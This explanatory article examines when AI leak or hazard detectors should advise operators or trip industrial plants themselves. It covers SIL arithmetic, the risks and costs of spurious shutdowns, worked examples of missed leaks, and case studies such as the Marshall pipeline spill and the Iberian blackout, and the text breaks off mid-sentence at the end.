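# Human oversight and assurance of AI systems that shut down industrial equipment

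## What is a safety shutdown, and where does AI come into it?

A safety shutdown, or trip, stops industrial equipment or moves it to a safe state when instruments detect a dangerous condition. Refineries, chemical works, pipelines and power stations have had automatic trips for decades. A safety instrumented system carries out the trip, using dedicated sensors, logic and valves or switches that are separate from the plant's everyday controls. Conventional systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Machine learning offers another way to recognise danger where a rule is hard to write, for instance in camera images or sound. Whether such software should stop a plant, and whether it should wait for a person to agree, are newer and much less settled questions.

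### One safety function, from sensor to valve

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to process-safety engineers, uses the example of a vessel that holds gas under pressure. Two transmitters measure the pressure and send their readings to a programmable safety controller, called the "logic solver". The controller applies an if-then rule. If the pressure rises above a set level, it closes the shutdown valve. The valve is the final element, the part that physically changes the process. Together these parts perform one safety function, a specific protective task, and a safety instrumented system may perform many. The international standard for process plants, IEC 61511, counts everything from sensor to final element as part of the system (first edition, in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Functional safety*, 2003), so the system can fail because of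 a stuck valve even when the controller works perfectly.

The safe state is the condition of the plant in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. For the vessel, that means a closed feed and a pressure below the limit. A demand occurs when the plant needs the function to act, for example because the outlet has blocked and the pressure is climbing. A missed shutdown is one where the valve stays open on a demand. If the valve closes without a demand, perhaps because a transmitter's reading has drifted upward, the result is a wrong shutdown, which engineers call a spurious trip.

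Designers can rarely reduce both errors with the same choice. Logic that acts when either transmitter reads high still works with one transmitter dead, but a single faulty high reading stops the plant. Logic that waits for both transmitters prevents that wrong shutdown, but one dead transmitter can make it miss a real emergency. Many shutdown valves also have a spring that closes them when the air supply fails, so a broken air line causes a wrong shutdown rather than a missed one. After a trip, the equipment should normally stay down until somebody resets it. Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), accepts self-resetting trips only with adequate justification.

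All of this has to happen within the process safety time, which is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing is done. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a blocked outlet would burst the vessel after 120 seconds and that the pressure takes 70 seconds to reach the trip point. The transmitter, the logic and the valve then have a total of 50 seconds to respond, so a valve that takes 60 seconds to close would close too late, however reliable it is. Lowering the trip point gives them more time but causes more unnecessary shutdowns during ordinary pressure swings.

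Reliability has its own measure, the probability of failure on demand: the chance that the safety function fails when a demand occurs. The awkward thing about a shutdown valve is that it may stand open for years, and if it has seized, nobody finds out until a demand or a test. Engineers therefore average over the interval between tests. If a dangerous hidden fault arises at rate λ and technicians test the valve every T years, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, which gives roughly

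PFD ≈ λT / 2

A valve that seizes on average once in a hundred years has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.005 if it is tested every year, and half that if it is tested twice a year.

Standards sort the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions with no more than about one demand a year, which HSE's guidance calls low demand mode, the bands are these:

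| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A higher safety integrity level (SIL) costs more, partly because of the hardware. It also brings stricter rules for engineering, operation and maintenance, so a company wastes money if it overestimates a risk and leaves people without enough protection if it underestimates one (Jahanian, 2025, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*).

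### Layers of protection

The trip is one of several barriers against an accident. IEC 61511 puts an inherently safe process design first and uses protective systems to deal with the remaining risk. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* reproduces the standard's picture of the layers, with the process design at the centre. The next layer is the basic control system, with its alarms and the operators who watch them. Mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, and the safety instrumented functions that prevent an accident come after that. The outer layers are the systems that limit damage after a failure, such as fire and gas detection, and finally the emergency response of the plant and the surrounding community.

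Engineers estimate the combined effect by multiplication, in a method called layers of protection analysis. In Jahanian's notation the frequency of the hazardous event is

w(HE) = w(IE) × p₁ × p₂ × …

where w(IE) is the frequency of the initiating event and each p is the probability that one layer fails. Say the vessel's control system fails dangerously once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, which is the figure HSE treats as typical of a well-designed system. The trip then faces a demand once in a hundred years. If the company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 20,000 years (again an invented figure), the trip may fail on at most one demand in 200. That is a probability of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. A valve that seizes once a century, with yearly tests, would use up the whole allowance before anyone had counted the transmitters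 and the controller.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event, which is the main reason for keeping protection separate from control. If the control system, the alarm and the trip all shared one pressure transmitter and it stuck at a normal reading, the controls would keep feeding gas, the alarm would not sound and the trip would not act, so a single fault would defeat all three layers. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) accordingly defines basic process control as a system that performs no safety instrumented function. HSE is also concerned about shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff, since one technician following a wrong procedure can disable two systems.

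This arithmetic suits gas detection less well than it suits pressure trips. A pressure trip acts before the hazardous event to prevent it, while a leak detector acts after gas has escaped. If the leak is the hazardous event, the detector's role is therefore mitigation. Jahanian argues that the usual methods suit mitigation poorly because there are more than two possible outcomes. There may be a small fire, a large one or none, depending on which of several functions work, and those functions often share equipment.

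### Fixed rules and learned models

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptibility, an automatic shutdown acts when "a measured condition crosses a threshold". An engineer can read the vessel's trip rule in a minute, test the controller with one signal just below the limit and one just above it, and be fairly sure what it will do at every other pressure.

A learned model replaces the rule with a calculation whose parameters come from examples. To build a leak detector, engineers collect images or recordings, label each one as leak or no leak, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels well enough. Then they test the model on examples they held back from training. In use, the model turns each new input into a score, and engineers could still wire a trip to a fixed limit on that score, much as they would with pressure.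 But pressure is a physical quantity that anyone can check with a second gauge, while the meaning of the score depends on the training examples.

Myklebust and colleagues call this "indirect implementation of specification" and list it among the typical challenges of AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, goes further and treats the training data as the specification. If the written requirement is "detect gas leaks" but the training examples show leaks only in dry weather and from one side of the machine, the engineers have in effect specified a detector of dry-weather leaks from that side. No one could tell this from the written requirement. Better written requirements cannot fully solve the problem. Adelard argues that if engineers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably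 build the function without AI. Learned models are attractive mainly for tasks that have no complete specification.

AI models are harder to test and repair than fixed rules. Engineers who test a pressure rule at two pressures can infer how it will behave at the pressures in between, but a model can be right on two nearly identical images and wrong on a third that lies between them. A programmer can correct the faulty line in a conventional rule, but retraining a model to remove one error can change its behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle correctly.

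The probability of failure on demand is also harder to estimate for a model than for a valve. Valves seize more or less at random, and plants can estimate how often from decades of records. A model, in principle, makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. Since nobody can list the inputs that cause mistakes, Adelard considers it more practical to treat the errors as random. Any failure probability for a learned trip then depends partly on the situations it will meet, and it can go out of date when those change, even if no component has worn out.

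Even so, a learned model does not necessarily perform worse than a fixed rule. For a camera image, there may be no usable fixed rule to compare it with.

### What AI does in plants in 2026

AI can enter a plant in four roles, and only the last of them puts it inside the trip.

Myklebust and colleagues suggest that engineers could use AI to compare a new hazard analysis with past ones, classify equipment failures, and turn safety requirements into a form that other software can read. NTNU's *Safety-critical systems for unmanned facilities* describes a more ambitious use on offshore platforms without crew, where AI would judge from live data whether the safety instrumented system could still respond to a demand. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, reports that operators have used AI to check safety protection equipment, but it had found no case of AI determining risk. Adelard reports that many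 proposals for nuclear plants concern design and maintenance, where people have a better chance of verifying an output before relying on it.

It can advise operators. A good recent example comes from Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which deals with leaks during the fuelling of ships. The model takes the first ten seconds of sensor readings after a leak begins, estimates how fast the hydrogen is escaping, and forecasts where it will spread, with a map of its own uncertainty. A conventional simulation would need hours. The operators can then act early, while a separate emergency shutdown with ordinary logic trips at the lower flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen in air. (The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a category for AI that stays outside the safety function in this way.)

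The results suggest why the trip stays conventional. In tests on measured and simulated releases in a 5.8-metre channel, the average error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second, for leaks that ranged from 0.04 to 1.27. That error is acceptable for a large leak but exceeds the smallest leak rate tested. The forecast concentrations were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, across values up to roughly 30%. Such a forecast is useful to an operator but would be an unreliable basis for a trip at 4%. The ten seconds of observation also use up part of the process safety time.

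Official Japanese examples have a similar layout. In one from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), a model predicts how much a pipe wall has thinned, and a person decides whether to measure it. A system independent of the model handles interlocks and shutdown.

AI can optimise control by continuously adjusting flows, levels or temperatures. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) announces such a product for the petrochemicals company Borouge International. This is the vendor's description of the product's purpose, not an operator's account of its performance. The product is meant for running the plant, not tripping it, but AI in the control layer can still affect safety, because the trip has to act more often if the AI makes dangerous deviations more frequent.

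Finally, AI can decide to shut equipment down. When that decision takes effect without a person's prior approval, the result is an autonomous shutdown. AI rarely has this role. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) observed that safety-critical subsystems built to IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, normally contain no AI. Two years later, Myklebust and colleagues expected AI to be used inside a safety function only "in rare cases", and noted that existing functional safety standards did not cover the extra steps it would need, such as preparing training data and monitoring for drift.

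The broadest survey of actual use is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, by HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025). It collected 247 uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey of industry in late 2024. Health and safety management, much of it drafting documents with language models, made up 25.9% of these uses. Control of plant or equipment, which includes vehicles and robots, made up 21.0%, monitoring of workers and workplaces 16.2%, and maintenance 3.6%. The remaining third fitted no category.

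The use closest to an AI shutdown is on a refuse lorry, where the system prevents the bin lift from operating when a worker is in the danger zone. This is an interlock, which blocks a hazardous action before it starts, and a wrong stop presumably delays the crew by a few seconds, far less disruption than tripping a refinery would cause. The survey can't be used to establish how many AI trips exist, because respondents were self-selected, mining and quarrying are barely represented, and the results are two years old in a fast-moving field. But its findings agree with the engineering literature up to October 2026, in which AI is mostly used for tasks surrounding the shutdown function while conventional logic does the tripping.

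AI could become part of a safety shutdown at a compressor station, which pushes natural gas along a pipeline. In this hypothetical example, an AI system looks for leaks in camera images and acoustic recordings, alongside conventional gas detectors that trip at a fixed gas level. The AI's output could go to an operator as a warning, or directly to the switches and valves that stop the compressors and isolate the gas.

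## How does the risk change when the AI acts instead of advising?

A false detection by the leak detector at the compressor station produces a misleading warning if the system only advises, but stops the gas flow if the system acts.

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant on cyber-physical risk, makes a general distinction between an AI system's capability and its authority. Capability is how well the system predicts, detects or optimises, and authority is what it can change in the plant. A system with little authority might propose a maintenance schedule. One with more might influence how the plant starts up or which alarms come first, and one with the most changes setpoints and operating sequences directly. As authority increases, fewer steps separate a digital error from a physical effect. Engineers assessing an adviser mainly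 ask whether it can give an unsafe answer, but once the system has authority over the process, they have to ask whether it can create an unsafe process condition.

Authority determines what an AI's errors can do, and capability determines how often they happen, so Koelemij's slogan, "Capability does not create risk. Authority does", goes a little too far. The kind of authority matters too. The leak detector can stop compressors and close valves, but it cannot start anything or raise a pressure, so it can do harm only by failing to stop the plant or by stopping it at the wrong time. Plants are already trying out much broader authority. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) describes a pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site in which an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford writes for Honeywell, the vendor, and doesn't report how many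 errors the agent made or how often operators stepped in, so the article is better evidence of where the industry is heading than of how safe the agent was.

### The same detector as adviser and as actor

An AI that only advises is not necessarily safer than one that acts, though people commonly assume that having a person make the final decision makes it safer. That person also makes mistakes, and some of them leave a valve open when it should close.

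Suppose the station has one leak in ten years. The AI misses 5% of leaks and raises 5.3 false alarms a year. The operator fails to act on 10% of true warnings, fails to notice 80% of the leaks the AI misses, and rejects 90% of false alarms. These figures are invented for illustration.

If 1,000 leaks occurred at stations like this one with the AI as an adviser, the AI would detect 950, and operators would fail to act on 95 of those warnings. The AI would miss the other 50, and operators would fail to notice 40 of them. In total, 135 leaks (13.5%) would not lead to a shutdown. Operators would also act on one false alarm in ten, causing about 0.5 wrong shutdowns a year at each station.

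If the AI closes the valves itself and the operator can still trigger a shutdown after noticing a leak, all 950 leaks that the AI detects lead to a shutdown. Operators again fail to notice 40 of the 50 leaks that the AI misses, so the arrangement fails on 4% of leaks. But every false alarm now stops the station, which happens 5.3 times a year.

In symbols, let m be the share of leaks the AI misses, a the share of true warnings the operator fails to act on, and n the share of missed leaks the operator also fails to notice. Then

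missed shutdowns when advising = (1 − m)a + mn

missed shutdowns when acting = mn

The difference, (1 − m)a, is the operator's failure to act on good warnings. Letting the AI act removes that failure, but it also removes the operator's protection against bad warnings. At a single station, the AI would catch one extra leak in about 105 years and cause 4.8 extra wrong shutdowns every year, or roughly 500 wrong shutdowns for each extra leak caught. Acting is therefore better only if a missed leak does more harm than 500 wrong shutdowns. That depends on how much harm a wrong shutdown does, which varies greatly between plants.

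The ratio is sensitive to the operator:

| Operator | Fails to act on true warnings | Rejects false alarms | Leaks missed, AI advising | Wrong shutdowns a year, AI advising | Extra wrong shutdowns per extra leak caught if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10% | 90% | 13.5% | 0.5 | about 500 |
| Prompt and discerning | 1% | 90% | 5.0% | 0.5 | about 5,000 |
| Sceptical | 40% | 99% | 42% | 0.05 | about 140 |
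| Accepts nearly everything | 1% | 10% | 5.0% | 4.8 | about 560 |

When the AI acts, the result in every row is 4% and 5.3. The case for autonomous shutdown is strongest when the operator is sceptical, because a sceptical operator rejects so many correct warnings. If the operator accepts nearly every warning, the plant gets almost the same results as if the AI acted alone.

Acting leads to fewer missed shutdowns than advising in all four rows, but only because the operator watches the plant just as closely in both arrangements. If operators instead stop looking for leaks once the AI controls the valves, acting fails on 5% of leaks. Advising the prompt operator in the second row fails on slightly fewer, 4.95%, and causes a tenth as many wrong shutdowns. With the original operator, who fails to act on 10% of warnings, advising misses fewer leaks than acting only if the AI itself misses more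 than a third of leaks, rather than 5%.

Comparing the two arrangements at the same alarm limit is also a bit unfair. An AI that advises can use a sensitive limit because the operator filters its output. For an AI that acts, engineers could require a higher score before it closes a valve, which would reduce false alarms but miss more leaks. In the example, the AI's own miss rate could rise from 5% to almost 17% before acting led to more missed shutdowns than advising. If the stricter limit also cut false alarms tenfold, to 0.5 a year, acting would match advising on both measures. Whether a real detector could do this depends on how well its scores separate leaks from everything else.

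Pipeline companies face the same adjustment with conventional equipment. EHS Daily Advisor's *GAO Looks At Pipeline Regs* distinguishes automatic shutoff valves, which close on sensor readings without human action, from remote-control valves, which wait for a command from a control room. It reports that some operators told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that tuning an automatic valve to avoid accidental closures can leave it open in a real emergency.

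The calculation leaves out the leaks that conventional gas detectors would catch in either arrangement and the chance that a valve sticks, whoever gives the command. It is also optimistic to assume that operators would fail to act on only 10% of true warnings. The AI raises about 56 false alarms for every true warning, and a true one comes about once in ten years, so many operators would never see one in their time at the station. Research on how people supervise automatic systems gives further reasons to doubt the assumption.

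### What else changes when the operator's approval goes

When the AI acts instead of advising, the plant first gains time. If a leak releases 0.1 kilograms of gas a second, and an operator spends ten minutes studying the images and phoning the site, 60 kilograms escape before the valves begin to close. Delays on pipelines can be far longer. GAO's *Pipeline Safety* (2013) found response times from minutes to days, and named quick isolation of the damaged section as the main advantage of valves that close automatically or by remote control. GAO could not measure the benefit precisely, because companies filled in the federal reporting form inconsistently and left some of the times blank. It also found that an accidental closure can cut off customers or even cause a rupture, and concluded that companies should decide case by case whether to install them. A US rule of April 2022 now requires automatic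 or remote-control valves on new and entirely replaced pipeline segments, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024).

An AI system is not necessarily this fast. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partner agencies from seven countries. The guidance warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, and that sending data through a cloud service can add delay. A leak detector that takes a minute to upload and process its images uses up some of the process safety time.

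When an AI acts, a single error can also shut down many sites at once. Suppose twenty stations along a pipeline run the same model, and a software update makes it misclassify steam in low winter sunlight as gas. On the first cold, bright morning, all twenty raise a false alarm. If the AI only advises, and each operator independently rejects 90% of false alarms, two stations shut down on average. If it acts, all twenty shut down within seconds and the pipeline stops. The yearly rate of wrong shutdowns may hardly change, but twenty at once are much harder to cope with than twenty spread over the year. CISA describes the general problem as a greater risk of cascading failure when actions become more tightly coupled. Human errors can spread too, for instance if every operator learned the same bad procedure, but twenty operators rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

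Without the approval step, the operator also can't correct the AI before it acts. An operator who rejects a false alarm often has information the AI lacks, such as the fact that a maintenance crew is venting gas on purpose. After an autonomous shutdown, that information can only help the operator restart the station sooner.

Second opinions can be wrong. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The local pump station shut itself down within minutes, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. Control-room staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a bubble in the line that more pumping pressure would clear. They restarted the line and pumped oil into it twice the next day, at 4 a.m. for an hour and again at 7:10 for at least 45 minutes. Canada's National Energy Board found that Enbridge misread a series of alarms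 over 17 hours, ignored its own procedures, and learned of the rupture from a telephone call.

At Marshall, the automatic shutdown worked, but people then reversed it. No AI was involved, and one accident is not enough to estimate how often operators dismiss good warnings. Still, it shows that a simple comparison of advising with acting leaves out the possibility that people will reverse the action. Letting an AI close the valves achieves little if staff who disbelieve it can reopen them without first checking for a leak. Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, treats such disagreements as a hazard in their own right, which a faulty sensor, a cyberattack or a human error can trigger.

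When the AI acts, responsibility also moves from the named operator who would have accepted or rejected its warning to the people who, months earlier, chose the alarm limit, approved the training data or installed the latest update. In some ways this is an improvement, since engineers in an office have longer to think than an operator on a night shift. But they are not there when a situation arises that they had not considered. Koelemij therefore wants companies to assign clear owners for decisions that AI supports, and to control changes to models and data sources. CISA extends this to suppliers, who should tell customers if they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also wants the plant to control when AI features are switched on or off.

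### Why advice still carries risk

An AI adviser can't move a valve itself, but it can lead the operator to move one by changing what they believe about the plant. Koelemij points out that recommendations influence how people interpret alarms and which repairs they do first.

Operators who come to trust the leak detector may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that there is no leak. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. In the example, if the operator no longer notices any of the leaks that the AI misses, the advisory arrangement fails on 14.5% of leaks instead of 13.5%, which is a small difference. But suppose the AI has also drifted, because someone moved a compressor and changed the background noise, and now misses 40% of leaks. An operator who still notices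 a fifth of those missed leaks would keep the total failure rate at 38%, while one who notices none would let it rise to 46%. Dependence on the AI does the most damage after the AI has got worse, and the people who depend on it are badly placed to notice the decline.

False alarms do harm even when the operator correctly rejects them, because each one takes attention from something else. CISA lists distraction and further human error among the effects. An intruder could also help to hide a real leak by suppressing the AI's warnings, whether the AI advises or acts. Triggering a false detection is more useful to an attacker when the AI acts, because the attacker can then stop the station without deceiving anyone. Calling a system advisory therefore doesn't settle how much assurance it needs or how EU law will classify it.

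### Should AI stay outside the protection layer?

Koelemij concludes that AI may optimise, advise and coordinate as long as people can monitor and override it, but that independent protection must remain deterministic and separate from it. AI should not be able to change trip settings, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. The reasoning comes from process safety, which assumes that every operator, sensor and controller will eventually be wrong. A plant therefore needs some protection that still works when its most capable system fails. If an AI both runs the process and guards it, one error could defeat both layers.

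This is a strong argument against letting an AI that controls the compressors also decide when to trip them. It is weaker against an AI that only detects leaks, because such a detector does not optimise anything and engineers can freeze its model so that the same input always gives the same output. Koelemij objects to "probabilistic, adaptive, or opaque" behaviour. A frozen model is not adaptive and may not be probabilistic, but it is still opaque, because nobody can read it and work out which leaks it will miss.

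CISA takes a similar position to Koelemij. It says AI "such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, and that companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person's approval. One reason it gives is that AI can invent plausible but false information. This is a familiar fault in language models but applies less well to a small sound classifier, and CISA itself mentions controllers that run small trained models to help maintain a known safe state.

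At least one product already goes beyond advising, in a limited way. General Monitors (2024) sells the Observer-i, an acoustic detector that uses a neural network to tell the sound of escaping gas from background noise. Its data sheet lists compressor stations as an application and certification to IEC 61508 at SIL 3. The network comes already trained, according to the manual from Gassonic (2014). Users can switch it off and have the detector respond to a simple sound level instead. By the maker's figures, the network increases the detection range in the noisiest areas from 7 metres to 17 for a methane leak of 0.1 kilograms a second. The data sheet does not explain what the SIL 3 certificate covers and gives no rate of missed leaks or false alarms in service. The detector tests its electronics and microphone every 15 minutes, but these tests would not reveal whether the network fails to recognise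 some kind of leak.

The best reason to use AI in the protection layer is that the conventional layer sometimes performs badly. A fixed gas detector measures only the gas that reaches it, so wind or poor positioning can cause it to miss a large leak nearby. Hilditch and McNay's *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates* examined 2,619 accidental gas releases on UK offshore installations between 1992 and 2015 and found that fixed detection systems missed 48.5% of them. In a 1999 analysis of eight years of releases, HSE estimated effective detection at about 60%. Both figures come from HSE's release records for overlapping periods, so the older figure does not independently confirm the newer one.

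Hilditch and McNay found that offshore gas detection systems missed 36.2% of major releases, 45.4% of significant ones and 54.4% of minor ones. They found little support for the common industry explanation that the problem is small leaks, which the detectors were never meant to find. Leaving out the minor releases raises the detection rate only from 51.5% to 55.5%. An AI that listens for the jet of escaping gas, or sees it on camera, does not have to wait for the gas to drift to a sensor. Excluding such an AI from the detection layer on principle would rule out a tool that might catch some of the releases the layer now misses.

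But the same study suggests a cheaper remedy. In experiments, detectors on a five-metre grid caught 97% of 64 simulated releases. When Hilditch and McNay examined the layouts of 27 real areas on 18 platforms, only 12 used this kind of grid, and only five of those reached 80% coverage. More detectors in better places might therefore have caught some of the missed releases without AI. The release records don't include the detector layouts, so nobody can say how many.

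The detection figures are also a better argument for installing the AI than for letting it act, because Koelemij's rule would still allow it to warn the operator. The rule does harm only when the fixed detectors miss a leak, the AI catches it and the operator then fails to act. If the detectors miss 36% of leaks, as they did with major releases offshore, and the rest of the example's figures hold, that happens in about 3% of leaks. I expect the share to be higher in practice, because an operator who sees an AI warning while every gas detector reads normal has good reason to doubt it. If operators dismissed half of such warnings, the share would rise to about 17%. The case for giving the AI authority is therefore strongest at a plant where fixed detectors often miss leaks even after engineers have improved the layout, and where operators wait for those detectors to confirm what the AI has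 found.

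## Is shutting down always the safe choice?

Engineers design most trips on the assumption that a wrong shutdown does almost no harm. If it did none at all, the AI at the compressor station could stop the gas at the slightest sign of a leak, and 500 wrong shutdowns for each extra leak caught would be acceptable. The assumption works well for most equipment, but the exceptions matter a good deal once software can trip a plant several times a year.

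### Why plants stop when in doubt

Shutting down equipment usually takes energy out of the process, for example by closing a gas valve or cutting power to a motor, so it helps against many hazards, including some that nobody has diagnosed yet. It also requires so little that a broken wire can have the same effect as pressing the stop button. Stop Category 0, the simplest stop in the machinery standards, just cuts the power, and the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill.

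In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) explain why engineers can certify a stop that cuts the power. They can calculate the reliability of the two heavy switches involved, and no software has to work afterwards. This reasoning fails for the paper's humanoid robot, which moves small cubes between workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. If someone walks in while the robot is walking and the controller cuts the power, the robot falls over, which is itself a hazard, so it has to halt and keep balancing instead.

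The team could use established methods to assess everything from the light curtain to the safety controller's stop command. After that, the stop depends on the robot's balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating, so the team did not claim certification for the complete function.

### Hazards of stopping and restarting

Ordinary plants also contain equipment whose supporting systems must keep running after it stops. A gas turbine that drives a compressor stays hot after a shutdown, and its bearings need oil to carry the heat away, so a shutdown that also cuts power to the oil pumps can wreck the machine. Stopping a chemical reactor's cooling pump is worse, because the reaction keeps producing heat.

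Equipment can remain dangerous for weeks after it is shut down. In October 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded and injured three workers after five weeks out of use, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. Staff thought the column was isolated, but it still held 1,200 gallons of a raw material for dyes, and steam leaking through closed valves heated the material until it decomposed.

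After a trip, somebody usually has to restart the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list hazards during restoration among the effects of spurious activation in the oil and gas industry, along with lost production and stress on components. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) calls start-up "a particularly vulnerable time". The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) quotes two widely circulated figures: that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, and that half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), an abstract from an industry congress, puts the share at about 65%.

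The evidence behind these numbers is old and rather thin. The fivefold figure goes back to a 1992 survey of large property losses. The 50% figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, who relied on articles from 1998. It estimates that a typical site spends less than 10% of its time in "transient operations" but has at least half of its incidents then, which would make the hourly incident rate at least nine times the rate in normal running. But its transient operations include runaway reactions, emergency actions by operators and losses of containment. Many of these are themselves incidents, or responses to one, so the figure doesn't measure how dangerous a restart is. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* says that the industry generally accepts the statistic, but that newer data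 to check it are not readily available.

CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), a safety bulletin from an industry-sponsored body, uses a smaller count and gives a different impression. Of 38 major incidents that CSB had investigated since 1998, only three (8%) occurred during the start-up of continuous process equipment, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. CSB doesn't investigate a random sample of accidents, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often accidents occur during start-up either.

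None of these sources looks separately at restarts of healthy equipment after a false alarm. Such a restart is probably safer than one after a long overhaul. At the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia, where an explosion killed two people in 2008, the CSB found that staff were restarting a unit after an extended outage, with untested equipment and a new control system that operators had not learned properly. A compressor station that tripped an hour ago has none of those problems. Still, 5.3 wrong trips a year mean about five unplanned restarts.

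Cost estimates come mostly from firms that sell safety engineering. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) says an unnecessary shutdown of a refinery or chemical plant can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives an example scale for the cost of a single wrong trip, from below €100,000 to €50 million. At an illustrative $300,000 each, the station's wrong trips would cost about $1.6 million a year.

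IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for every safety function, as Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. Ye writes that engineers are often preoccupied with the safety integrity level and neglect this requirement, even though staff may bypass a function that trips too often.

### The Iberian blackout

A shutdown can also hurt people far from the plant. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in the most severe European blackout in over twenty years. A panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators carried out the official investigation, which is summarised in *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel found no single cause. One factor was a cascade of generators disconnected by conventional, non-AI systems that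 protect them from high voltage.

The cascade depended on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Spain's large renewable plants were absorbing it in a fixed ratio to their output, so if a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less and did less to hold the voltage down.

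In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, operators had damped two oscillations in the grid by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Around 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) notes that the plants connected through it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Losing that absorption raised the voltage further. Plants near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, removing 727 megawatts, and another 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France opened.

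The Granada transformer tripped although the 400-kilovolt grid was at only 417.9 kilovolts, inside the normal European range of 380 to 420. Its relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants had limits below the required voltage, and others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The emergency plans worked as designed and disconnected customers to save the grid, but the designers had mainly expected a shortage of generation, not excess voltage.

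Some of the sequence remains uncertain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) said that the panel's first, factual report could not explain the Badajoz trips or most of those that followed. The trips were only part of the cause of the collapse. Conventional power stations gave too little voltage support, and operators had to manually switch some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage, which took far too long.

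The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* (2025) reported that at least seven people died from indirect consequences, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators.

A relay that protects one transformer acts on a local measurement. When a series of relays trip, each disconnection may be reasonable for the equipment it protects, yet make the next one more likely and more harmful. An AI trained only on data from its own site would have the same limitation. The harm of a wrong shutdown depends on the state of the network. Stopping a compressor station on a mild day may inconvenience nobody, but stopping it in a freezing week, when the neighbouring station is already down, could leave a town without heating.

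Operators could in principle calculate some of this in advance. Albustami and Taha developed a method for predicting which relays would trip next after a given event, such as one plant tripping. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that set off a second trip within the relays' response time. A pipeline company could similarly calculate how long its network could keep operating without each station and update the AI's trip limit accordingly.

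### How many of the AI's trips would be real?

The leak detector decides once a minute, so it makes 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 decisions a year. If one decision in 100,000 is a false positive, which sounds excellent, the station has about 5.3 wrong trips a year. Real leaks come once in ten years and the AI catches 95% of them, which gives 0.095 correct trips a year. The share of trips that are real is

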